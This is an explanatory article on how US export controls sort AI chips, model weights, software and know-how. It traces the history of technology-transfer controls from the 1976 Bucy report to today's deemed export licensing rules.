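# Export controls on AI: finished models versus the knowledge used to build them

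## How export control law sorts objects, software and technology

Export controls are laws that require companies and people to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or information to another country. Their main purpose is to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from governments and groups that might use them. They also affect much civilian trade, because the same machine tool or computer chip can be used in a car factory or a missile programme. Officials call items with both civilian and military uses "dual-use".

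The United States controls exports through two main systems. The State Department licenses military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department covers most other trade under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Both systems distinguish a finished object from the information needed to make it, and AI fits that distinction awkwardly. An AI model is a file of numbers that works once loaded onto suitable computers, while the knowledge of how to train one is in code, documents and people's heads.

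### What "subject to the EAR" means

In the EAR, "item" means commodities, software and technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software or technology. Before exporters ask whether they need a licence, they have to know whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made product is also generally subject to the EAR if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. For some sensitive content, the threshold is zero. Certain foreign products are covered even without American parts because their makers used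 specified American technology or software to produce them.

Items that another agency controls exclusively, such as arms and nuclear reactor equipment, are not subject to the EAR and fall under that agency's rules instead. Published information and the results of fundamental research are also not subject to the EAR, with few exceptions. The EAR also exclude information that does not meet the legal definition of "technology", so whether they cover know-how depends largely on that definition.

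An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and BIS warns readers not to confuse the two. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

### The control list and the items it leaves out

What an item is, for these purposes, depends on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Part 738*, the official guide to reading it, describes ten numbered categories, from nuclear materials (0) through electronics (3) and computers (4) to aerospace and propulsion (9). Every category has the same five groups, lettered A to E. In electronics, the groups hold entries like these:

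| Group | What it holds | An entry in electronics |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equipment, assemblies and components | 3A090, advanced AI chips |
| B | Test, inspection and production equipment | 3B001, machines for making chips |
| C | Materials | 3C992, light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits |
| D | Software | 3D001, software for developing or producing listed electronics |
| E | Technology | 3E001, know-how for developing or producing listed electronics |

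Each entry's code is its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category and the letter gives the group. The remaining digits indicate why the government controls the item (such as national security, missile technology or nuclear nonproliferation) and distinguish neighbouring entries.

Each entry lists its reasons for control, and for most entries the exporter looks these up on a chart of countries. BIS gives the hypothetical example of a $10,000 item, controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, being shipped to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, so the exporter needs a licence unless a standing exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments covers this item only up to $5,000, so it does not apply. The entry allows a different exception, and the exporter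 then checks its conditions.

An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry gets the label EAR99. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Classification ECCN*, a guide for the university's exporters, describes EAR99 items as generally low-technology consumer goods that do not usually need a licence. But a new and powerful item can also be EAR99 until BIS writes an entry for it. BIS keeps a temporary series of codes for urgent cases. In August 2026, eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the rules, still lists one piece of AI software in that series, a program for training a neural network to find objects such as vehicles and houses in geospatial imagery. BIS added it in January 2020, and the last expiry date beside it is January 2023.

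### Technology, and the part of it that counts

BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, defines technology as "information necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The term covers information about an item, not the item itself. That information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, computer-aided design files, conversations and whatever a visitor can learn by looking at a machine. When engineers modify an existing design, they create a new item, and the information used to make the modification is technology for developing or producing that new item.

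Three of the words in the definition have meanings of their own:

- **Development** covers all stages before serial production, among them design research, design analysis, the building and testing of prototypes, and pilot production schemes.
- **Production** covers all the stages of making the thing, from product engineering and manufacture to assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
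- **Use** means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. An entry may name only some of these six, and then it controls only those.

The glossary also includes "build-to-print" technology, a more limited kind of know-how. It is production information that lets a capable manufacturer make a part from drawings without learning why the designer chose its shape or how to improve the production process.

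Software is defined separately as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into a form a computer can execute. Source code is the version that programmers write and read. For items controlled on national security grounds, the eCFR records an official understanding that source code may fall under the software controls alone or under both the software and technology controls.

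The word "required" limits control to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". Without it, "information necessary for production" could cover most of what an engineering degree teaches. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product X, which is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. A manufacturer using production technologies A, B and C can reach at most 399 megahertz. Adding D and E brings the product to 400 or above. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though making the faster version also takes A, B and C.

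The controlled characteristic can be an intended use rather than a number. If an entry covers aircraft specially designed for military use, any technology unique to making an aircraft military is "required", however minor.

Under the General Technology Note, which applies across the whole list, the export of technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item is controlled under the terms of the relevant category. Such technology stays controlled even when somebody applies it to a less sensitive product, so D and E remain controlled if a manufacturer also uses them in a slower model. As an exception, a company that lawfully exports a product may generally send the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it, but nothing about how to design or manufacture it.

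### One chip under three entries

An advanced AI chip shows the scheme at work. The chip itself belongs in 3A090 if it passes a threshold of computing power that the entry calls total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold in eCFR. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion and scores nearly 16,000. A smaller data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in the top tier if it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon, which at 1,600 points means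 a chip area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Computers that contain such chips have their own entry, 4A090.

Software for designing the chip falls under 3D001 if it was "specially designed" for developing or producing chips of this kind. The definition of that phrase is broad but excludes several classes of item, including software developed for general purposes, if documents from the time show this. A layout tool written for one company's AI chips would probably be covered, but a general-purpose spreadsheet program used by the same engineer would not. 3D001 does not cover the programs that customers later run on the chip, because those programs do not develop or produce it.

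3E001 covers only the "required" part of the knowledge of how to make the chip. BIS's *Part 770*, a set of official interpretations, gives the example of a plant that adds special steps to its standard process to make chips that withstand radiation. The know-how for the added steps needs evaluating under 3E001, while the standard process keeps its classification. For an AI chip, the equivalent test is whether a given piece of design or process knowledge is peculiarly responsible for getting the chip past the thresholds in 3A090. That can be hard to determine for a manufacturing process that also makes phone processors, because different products may share "required" technology.

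The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) listed 3D001 and 3E001 as the companions of 3A090 when the chip entry was new, and the August 2026 list has the same cross-references. A company that ships the chip abroad exports a 3A090 commodity. If it emails the manufacturing recipe to someone abroad, or explains it to them by telephone, it exports 3E001 technology. Explaining the recipe to a foreign engineer inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

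Classification is also separate from the government's willingness to grant a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It changed how officials judge an application, but not which entry a chip belongs in.

### Controls that do not depend on the list

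An end-use control is a licence requirement triggered by who will use an item and for what, and it can apply to items that are not on the list. An American pump classified as EAR99 may go to a Chinese bottling plant without a licence, but the seller needs one if it knows that the pump will help produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes the most advanced generations. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Other end-use controls cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and certain military users. BIS also publishes an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence.

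BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it in an "is-informed" letter that a specified export, or exports to a specified destination or customer, now need a licence because of the risk of a prohibited end use. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public rulemaking that usually precedes a change to the list. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to obtain licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

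### The military rules and the international lists

ITAR calls know-how "technical data". This is roughly the information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify a military item on the US Munitions List. It also includes software directly related to such an item, whereas the EAR lists software separately. An exporter checks the Munitions List first. If that list describes the item, the State Department's rules apply and the exporter doesn't need to consult the Commerce Department's list.

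Much of the American dual-use list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. The Arrangement issues no licences and its lists are not directly binding, so each member implements them through its own law. The European Union does this through its 2021 dual-use regulation, which applies in every member state, although national authorities decide on most licences. The EU list has the same ten categories and five letters as the American list, along with a General Technology Note and a similar concept of "required" technology. A code such as 3E001 therefore refers to electronics technology on both lists, but the contents can differ because the United States has added its own controls.

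### The AI things that need classifying

A neural network is a very long calculation. Its *architecture* specifies how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how they connect. Engineers write the architecture as source code, which is often short. The *training code* is usually much longer. It feeds data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times across thousands of chips.

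*Model weights* are the numbers that result from training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, stored in files that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developers trained it. In an *open-weight release*, the developer lets anyone download the weights. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the developer and the companies it trusts to run the model. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry to its control list for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry and would rescind it.

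Most people use closed models through *hosted access*. They send a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The weights never leave the provider's machines, and the provider can refuse a request or close an account.

A model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. An *agent scaffold* is software that runs the model repeatedly to carry out a task. It gives the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a way to run programs. When the model's output calls for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to a record of the work and runs the model again. It continues until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. The same scaffold can often work with several models, hosted or downloaded.

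*Capability research* aims to improve what AI systems can do through better architectures, training methods, and recipes for choosing and mixing data. Its results may be a paper, a page of code or an internal record of failed experiments. Some of the knowledge involved is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice or from colleagues and find it hard to write down.

In *distillation*, a developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities. Hosted access to the first model can be enough, so the developer may never have seen its weights or training code.

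Training code plainly contains software and, as source code, may also be technology. It is less obvious whether model weights, hosted models and training recipes count as commodities, software, technology or none of these. A file of weights is not a sequence of instructions in the way an ordinary program is, and it does not explain how to build anything. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not a copy of the model. A training recipe looks like technology, but the General Technology Note covers only know-how required for something already on the control list.

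## Why know-how came to be controlled separately from goods

Before 1940 the United States had no law for stopping peacetime exports of militarily useful goods or information to possible enemies. American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan, and Japan's arms industry seems to have benefited considerably, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. In July 1940 Congress let the President prohibit exports of military equipment and of the machinery, tools and materials for making it. Specifications and blueprints also came under federal oversight that year, according to Stefan Link in Epstein, Link and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIV-8* (2022), a set of historians' reviews of Mario Daniels and John Krige's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022). The book dates the invention of controls on unclassified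 know-how to the years between 1917 and 1945.

In the Export Control Act of 1949, Congress turned the wartime powers into a peacetime system aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc. Wallerstein and Snyder point out in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that the Act let the executive branch decide which products and which technical data needed a licence, with little public comment or court review. The regulations eventually set separate procedures for products and technical data. By the 1980s their definition of technical data, like today's definition of technology, covered both manuals and engineers' spoken advice.

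NATO's strategy made such information more valuable. In the early 1950s the alliance stopped trying to match the Soviet bloc in numbers of troops and weapons and decided to rely on better technology. To stay ahead, it had to keep that technology from the other side. But during the détente of the early 1970s, the United States and its allies approved the export of entire automotive and semiconductor plants to the Soviet Union. The Defense Department then asked a group of outside experts and officials what technology the country was giving away.

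### The Bucy report

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a Defense Science Board study, is usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, the executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments who led it. Its four subcommittees, staffed mostly by industry executives, studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices (Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the last). All four concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than anything else in export policy.

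A country that imports a computer can use it, but eventually the machine wears out or newer ones overtake it, and the country has to buy another. The task force did not say this, but it observed that communist governments now wanted know-how so that they could "permanently improve their national capabilities" and stop relying on imports. A country that knows how to design and manufacture a product can go on to make its successors. The seller's government also cannot recall know-how once it is out, which is why the task force called its release "an irreversible decision".

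This would be a poor reason for treating products more leniently if products gave away the know-how, but the task force thought they seldom did. It judged that reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it was made, was "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current methods. A product could still show a foreign team which approach had succeeded, so the team would not have to try the others.

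Know-how moves best, on this account, when the owner is trying to pass it on. In an "active" relationship the receiver asks for specific information, applies it, runs into new problems and asks again, often for several years. In a "passive" one the receiver gets only products or information that the owner already offers to the public. The subcommittees rated 17 kinds of transfer:

| Rating | Kinds of transfer |
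|---|---|
| Highly effective | Turnkey factories (which the seller hands over ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with ongoing contact; training |
| Effective | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
| Moderately effective | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
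| Low effectiveness | Licences without know-how; products without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The task force admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary", although the four groups had agreed closely. They based it on the experience of people in the industries rather than on measurements of what particular buyers had learned. The ranking places engineering documents below teaching but well above product sales, so it doesn't imply that documents convey little.

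The task force said that even with good teaching, a recipient needed a clear, funded goal, competent people who would apply the technology themselves, and an industrial base able to supply parts, instruments and equipment. It believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these.

The panel wanted controls to protect "lead time", which its members called extremely perishable, and none of them expected controls to preserve a lead forever. If both countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the panel said, officials should compare what the buyer would gain immediately with what it would soon learn anyway. Officials should refuse to transfer the key elements of a technology if the United States had made a jump based on a new concept. Promises about civilian use would not help, because nobody can inspect how a country applies what its engineers have learned.

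The recommendations would have loosened some controls and tightened others. Exporters were sending the Commerce Department more than 200 licence requests a day, and its staff seemed to give product sales and technology transfers equal attention. The panel wanted officials to approve most commercial product sales quickly and spend the time saved on examining transfers of know-how. It also wanted a drastically shorter control list at CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc.

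Bucy's employer, Texas Instruments, had an interest in the outcome. Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, note that Bucy had put very similar views to Congress in 1974, before the task force existed, and had warned that selling know-how to state-owned firms would create competitors. They accuse him of treating the national interest and the company's interest as the same thing, but not of bad faith. Universities were supposed to take part in the study but did not, although its recommendations extended to scientific exchanges and the training of foreign students. Universities' later resistance helped bring about a 1985 policy that protected fundamental research.

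### Keystone equipment

Some equipment did not fit the division between products and know-how. The task force used the term "keystone equipment" for a manufacturing, inspection or test machine that completes a production line and lets the owner use the whole line. Such a machine is most critical when everything else on the line is ordinary. If a factory has the furnaces, lathes and trained staff to make a strategic product and lacks only one machine, selling it that machine gives it the ability to make the product.

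The Defense Science Board noted that such a machine does not show the buyer how to design the product or explain the manufacturing process as a whole. But computer-controlled equipment, which the panel named as a common example, has some of a good operator's skill built into it. It works faster and more precisely than general-purpose tools, can switch between products, and gives its owner a base for developing further production skills. This makes it hard to separate the goods from the know-how, and model weights raise a similar difficulty.

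A 1978 licence application showed how the categories worked in practice. Dresser Industries of Dallas wanted to supply the Soviet Union with a turnkey factory for making the drill bits used in deep oil wells, along with a computer-controlled electron beam welder. As Fogleman and Viator recount, Dresser could have exported the bits themselves without the kind of licence it needed for the blueprints, specifications and training, and for the welder's computer control. The Defense Department checked its draft list of critical technologies, did not find this one, and approved the sale. After public criticism, it asked Bucy for a second opinion. Bucy recommended refusal, arguing that deep-well technology had potential military uses, but President Carter let the licences stand.

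### The 1979 Act and its list

The Kama River truck plant in the Soviet Union did more than any other case to discredit the existing system. About forty American companies had contracts worth more than $550 million to help build it, and the US government had licensed the technology on the understanding that the plant would make civilian trucks. In May 1979 Congress heard reports that Soviet military units were using the trucks, and the Soviet army then used them to support its invasion of Afghanistan. The United States revoked the licences for spare parts in January 1980, but it could not take back the factory, and a manufacturer in an allied country promptly exported similar products to the plant.

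Congress wrote the Bucy approach into the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It called for "special emphasis" on controlling technology, and on goods that contribute significantly to its transfer. It also told officials not to assume that they could devise effective safeguards against military diversion. The Secretary of Defense was to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, giving priority to three categories taken almost word for word from the task force:

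- arrays of design and manufacturing know-how;
- keystone manufacturing, inspection and test equipment;
- goods that come with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them.

A technology belonged on the list only if the controlled countries lacked it and it would let one of them make a significant advance in a military system. Congress wanted the entries to be specific enough to guide licensing officials and intended them to become part of the Commerce Department's control list.

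The list grew quickly. The armed services proposed about 800 technologies, which the Defense Department cut to a working list of 138 that filled less than three pages. By 1982 the classified version had more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 of supporting documents. David Wilson, who co-chaired a joint working group of the Defense Department and universities, told Congress in 1983 that it seemed to be "a catalog of all technologies in the country today". Peter Sharfman of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said the list was so broad because it was hard to find a technology with no military relevance at all. Its length defeated Bucy's purpose of freeing officials from examining nearly everything. Because the full version was secret, exporters and scientists could not check whether their work was on it.

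One argument for the length is that a short list had not worked either. The Dresser application went through partly because drill-bit technology was not among the 138 names, and the Defense Department conceded that a technology might be critical without being listed. To guide a licensing official, an entry has to give the temperature, speed or precision at which a technology becomes critical, and that takes space. The department later replied that critics had mistaken the function of the longer document, which it described as a technical reference containing recommendations, not a control list, and as useful outside export licensing.

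The second part of that reply has some support. *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that Defense Department staff used the list to decide which weapons to protect against tampering and to analyse industrial espionage. Export licence reviewers did not use it, because they considered its more than 500 data sheets too broad and out of date. They telephoned experts they trusted instead. The department had already cut the programme's budget from $4 million to about $1.5 million in 2011 and stopped updating the list.

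DoD then asked to be released from its duty to produce the list, without success, the DoD Inspector General (2016) reported. Meanwhile, it was using the State and Commerce Departments' control lists as technical references, although the critical technologies list was supposed to inform the Commerce Department's list. In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress ordered a new list that would include manufacturing capabilities and research areas as well as technologies, according to GAO.

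### What happened when know-how moved

The reasoning behind a list can be right even if the list is badly kept. It is hard to tell whether controls on know-how achieved their purpose. Mark Wilson, a reviewer in Epstein and colleagues, complained that Daniels and Krige rarely say which approaches worked better. Another reviewer, Alex Wellerstein, replied in effect that nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. But the task force also made claims about how technology spreads, and we can compare those claims with actual cases.

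**Jet engines.** The hot section of a jet engine is the combustor and the turbine behind it, where the gas can be hotter than the melting point of the blades. Manufacturers keep the blades intact by casting each one as a single crystal of metal, running cooling air through narrow passages inside it and coating it with ceramic. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* lists hot-section technology among the exports that have caused controversy. The engines themselves are sold to airlines around the world. Chinese airlines have flown Western jets since the 1970s, so Chinese engineers have had decades to study the engines, yet China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM International, a French-American company. That supports the task force's view of reverse engineering, although the cost of proving a new engine safe and reliable is also a barrier.

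Direct teaching can be slow too. In 1975 Rolls-Royce sold China a licence to build the Spey, a military engine, and supplied drawings and training. Chinese-built engines passed their tests by about 1980, but full domestic production did not follow until around 2003. China had no aircraft ready for the first engines, and its industry had trouble with materials and parts. The task force rated this kind of transfer highly effective under certain conditions, but China lacked two of them, a firm goal and a sufficient industrial base.

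An earlier sale had the opposite result. In 1946 and 1947 Britain sold the Soviet Union several dozen Rolls-Royce jet engines, including the Nene. Soviet engineers copied the Nene, and by November 1950 MiG-15 fighters with engines derived from it were fighting American aircraft over Korea. The Soviets could copy it in about four years because the design was fairly simple and they already had experienced engine designers. How much people can learn from examining a product seems to depend on how far behind its makers they are.

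Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The most advanced machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes, which let the shipyard shape large propellers very accurately. A smoother, more exact propeller makes less noise, so navies have more difficulty detecting the submarine. The exporters had obtained permission by describing the machines as simpler models.

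The nine-axis milling machines were keystone equipment in almost exactly Bucy's sense. The Soviet Union already knew how to build submarines, and it could start cutting better propellers as soon as the machines were running, although it did not learn from the purchase how to make such machines. American officials blamed the sale for the quieter submarines that appeared in the 1980s. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian investigators later found that other Western firms had sold the Soviet Union similar tools in the 1970s.

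**Centrifuge designs.** Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European company that enriches uranium by spinning it in gas centrifuges. He helped translate secret German design documents and went home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first small amount of uranium in 1978 and probably had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The documents and Khan's experience gave Pakistan a decade's worth of development without a willing teacher. But Pakistan also relied on capable engineers, an urgent reason to succeed after India's nuclear test of 1974, and thousands of specialised parts bought from European firms.

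Khan's network later sold the same technology to Iran and Libya, with very different results. Iran obtained drawings and sample parts in 1987 and announced nineteen years later, in 2006, that it had enriched uranium in a chain of 164 centrifuges. Libya began buying in 1997 and received complete machines, components in bulk and drawings of a nuclear weapon, but when it gave up the programme in December 2003 it had assembled only a handful of centrifuges into a working chain. Pakistan, Iran and Libya had much of the same information, so the difference in their results must come largely from their engineers, their industries and how hard their governments pushed.

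Engineers in the airframe and instrument industries told Bucy's panel that much of their technology was in a firm's "corporate memory", meaning the experience and organisation of a group. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a related argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapon designers and concluded that computer models and written records could not replace judgement, which designers acquired by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. They argued that if designers retired without training successors, some of this ability would disappear and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

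The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, which suggests that written information was not enough. The American project took about three years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test a close copy until August 1949. Britain had several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it did not test a bomb until 1952. However, both countries also had to build reactors and chemical plants to produce plutonium, which could account for much of the time even if the design had been easy.

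An American experiment gives reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is much of an obstacle to a first, crude design. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they did not have to shape plutonium or cast explosives to fine tolerances, the stages where a newcomer would have the most to learn by hand.

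## Deemed exports and controls on technical assistance

Much of the know-how in these cases moved with people such as Khan. The United States controls such movement in two ways. Under the deemed export rule, a company that shows or explains controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Other rules restrict the help Americans may give to certain foreign projects, even if that help includes no controlled item.

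### What counts as a deemed export

Until 1994, the Commerce Department counted a disclosure inside the United States as an export only if the person making it knew or intended that the information would leave the country. It then dropped that condition. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a deemed export is a release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, whether or not that person plans to leave.

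A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), or a person admitted as a refugee or granted asylum. Foreign companies and governments also count. An employer therefore needs no deemed export licence for a Chinese engineer with a green card, but may need one for a Chinese colleague who does the same job on a temporary visa.

BIS treats the release as an export to the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. An Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian. The latest status is usually easy to document and gives some idea of where a person has settled, though it can be a poor guide to loyalty. ITAR is stricter and treats a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds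 permanent residency, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's glossary for its researchers.

The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Programmers can read source code to learn how a program works and adapt its methods. Object code is very hard to read, so a person can run it without learning much about the program's design. A company in California can let a Chinese employee run a compiled chip-simulation program without a licence, but it may need one before showing that employee the source code. This difference applies only inside the United States, because sending either form abroad is an export of software.

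A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. The older wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), referred simply to visual inspection of American equipment and facilities, which made a factory tour sound like a release in itself. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) clarified that inspection can be by eye, ear or touch, but must actually reveal controlled technology. A visitor who glances at a furnace, for example, probably doesn't learn the temperatures and gas flows that make the process work.

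BIS also explained that theoretical or potential access to controlled technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. If a foreign employee has the password to a file on the firm's server containing a controlled recipe, no release happens until the employee reads the file. However, anyone who gives out a password knowing that the recipient will use it to obtain controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for handing over the technology itself. If a hacker breaks in, BIS holds the hacker responsible for the release, unless the victim was complicit.

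The older definition also listed the use abroad of personal knowledge or experience gained in the United States. BIS dropped this in 2016 because it thought the provisions on inspection and exchanges already covered it. An engineer who explains a controlled process from memory to staff at a factory in another country is still exporting technology.

The same principle applies outside the United States, where the term is "deemed reexport". BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a company in country A that has received controlled American technology and employs somebody from country B. If sending the technology to country B would require a licence, the company may also need one to share it with that employee. The 2016 rule exempts many such cases, including sharing with regular employees who hold only the nationalities of close American allies.

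### One engineer, three possible nationalities

Suppose a company in Texas makes analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn radio signals into numbers. Its fastest models are on the control list because they are useful in radar. The know-how for producing them falls under 3E001, and BIS controls it for national security reasons. The company wants to put a new engineer in charge of production. The engineer was born in Shanghai and has a temporary work visa.

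If the engineer's latest citizenship is Canadian, the company needs no licence, because the relevant column of the country chart has no X for Canada. If it is German, the chart requires a licence, but a standing exception for technology going to friendly countries would normally cover the release once the engineer has promised in writing not to pass the technology to certain other countries. If the engineer has only Chinese citizenship, that exception is unavailable and the company must get a licence before the training starts.

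A green card would remove the license requirement, even if the engineer's knowledge and duties stayed the same. If the converter were a military item under ITAR, a Canadian or German passport would not help much, because the State Department would also count the engineer's former Chinese citizenship. Its policy is to refuse exports of military technology to China.

### Licences and technology control plans

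In the guidelines for deemed export applications on its web page *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, BIS asks employers for the employee's place of birth, education, military service and every job since graduation, with an explanation of any gaps. The application also describes the technology and what the employee will do with it, and usually puts the value of the transfer at a nominal $1. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it could license the same technology to the employee's home country, it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion, and the employer agrees to BIS's conditions.

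The standard conditions limit the licence to two years and the technology to the minimum the job requires. The employee must certify in writing that they understand the restrictions. One set of conditions for chip engineers caps the technology at the 65-nanometre generation, which manufacturers introduced in the mid-2000s, and excludes know-how for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It also excludes "neutral network technology". "Neutral" is presumably a misprint for "neural", and the phrase probably refers to the specialised neural computers that have long been on the control list.

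The employer should also describe its *technology control plan*, the written arrangements for keeping foreign staff away from technology they have no licence to see. A typical plan lists the controlled projects and the people who may work on them, and limits access to the relevant rooms and network folders to those people. It also covers visitors, training and what happens when somebody changes teams or leaves. Universities use similar plans when a laboratory accepts export-restricted work.

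In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment manufacturer, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee. According to BIS, the company knew it needed a licence and applied for one, but let him keep seeing the technology while it waited for a decision.

### How many licences employers seek

GAO counted 822 deemed export licences approved in fiscal 2001 and three applications refused. Two decades later, the annual number of applications was not much larger. BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* gives worldwide totals for five years and the outcomes for Indian nationals:

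| Year | Applications, all nationalities | Applications, Indian nationals | Approved (Indian nationals) | Denied (Indian nationals) | Returned without action (Indian nationals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 969 | 93 | 79 | 0 | 14 |
| 2019 | 1,308 | 85 | 66 | 0 | 19 |
| 2020 | 1,207 | 103 | 92 | 0 | 11 |
| 2021 | 924 | 116 | 99 | 0 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,457 | 112 | 102 | 1 | 9 |

BIS returns an application without action when, for example, it is incomplete or the employer needs no licence.

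Chinese nationals account for more deemed export licence applications than any other nationality. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports 482 such applications in 2020, about two fifths of that year's worldwide total, of which BIS denied three. In fiscal 2002, deemed exports made up 40 percent of the 777 licences that BIS approved for China. By contrast, BIS received only six deemed export applications for Taiwanese nationals in 2022 and approved them all.

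These are small numbers for a country with so many foreign engineers. In fiscal 2022 immigration officials approved about 440,000 petitions for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The gap doesn't prove that employers are breaking the rule, because most of those jobs involve no controlled technology and many of the workers come from countries whose citizens can see the technology they work with without a licence. But BIS learns about a release mainly when an employer applies for a licence, so its figures don't show how many employers should have applied and didn't.

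The low refusal rate could mean that licensing has little effect, or that employers apply only for people and projects likely to be approved. Even an approved licence can restrict what an employee sees, as the conditions for chip engineers do.

### Attempts to tighten or replace the rule

GAO complained in 2002 that the Commerce Department attached security conditions to almost all deemed export licences but had no way of checking whether employers followed them. In March 2004, the department's Inspector General made two proposals that would have greatly expanded the deemed export rule.

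The Inspector General recommended two changes to the deemed export rules. The first was to consider a person's country of birth as well as their latest citizenship or residency. A scientist who had left Iran as a baby and lived in Britain ever since would then have counted as Iranian. The second concerned "use" technology, which BIS understood to mean information covering all six activities in the definition, from operation to refurbishing. The Inspector General wanted information covering any one of the six to be enough. Teaching a foreign student to operate a controlled laboratory instrument could then have required a licence, even if the student's research was unrestricted.

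BIS asked for public comments on these ideas in March 2005 and received more than 300, mostly hostile. Universities said they would have to inventory their equipment and check the birthplace of everyone who used it. BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006 and kept the existing tests.

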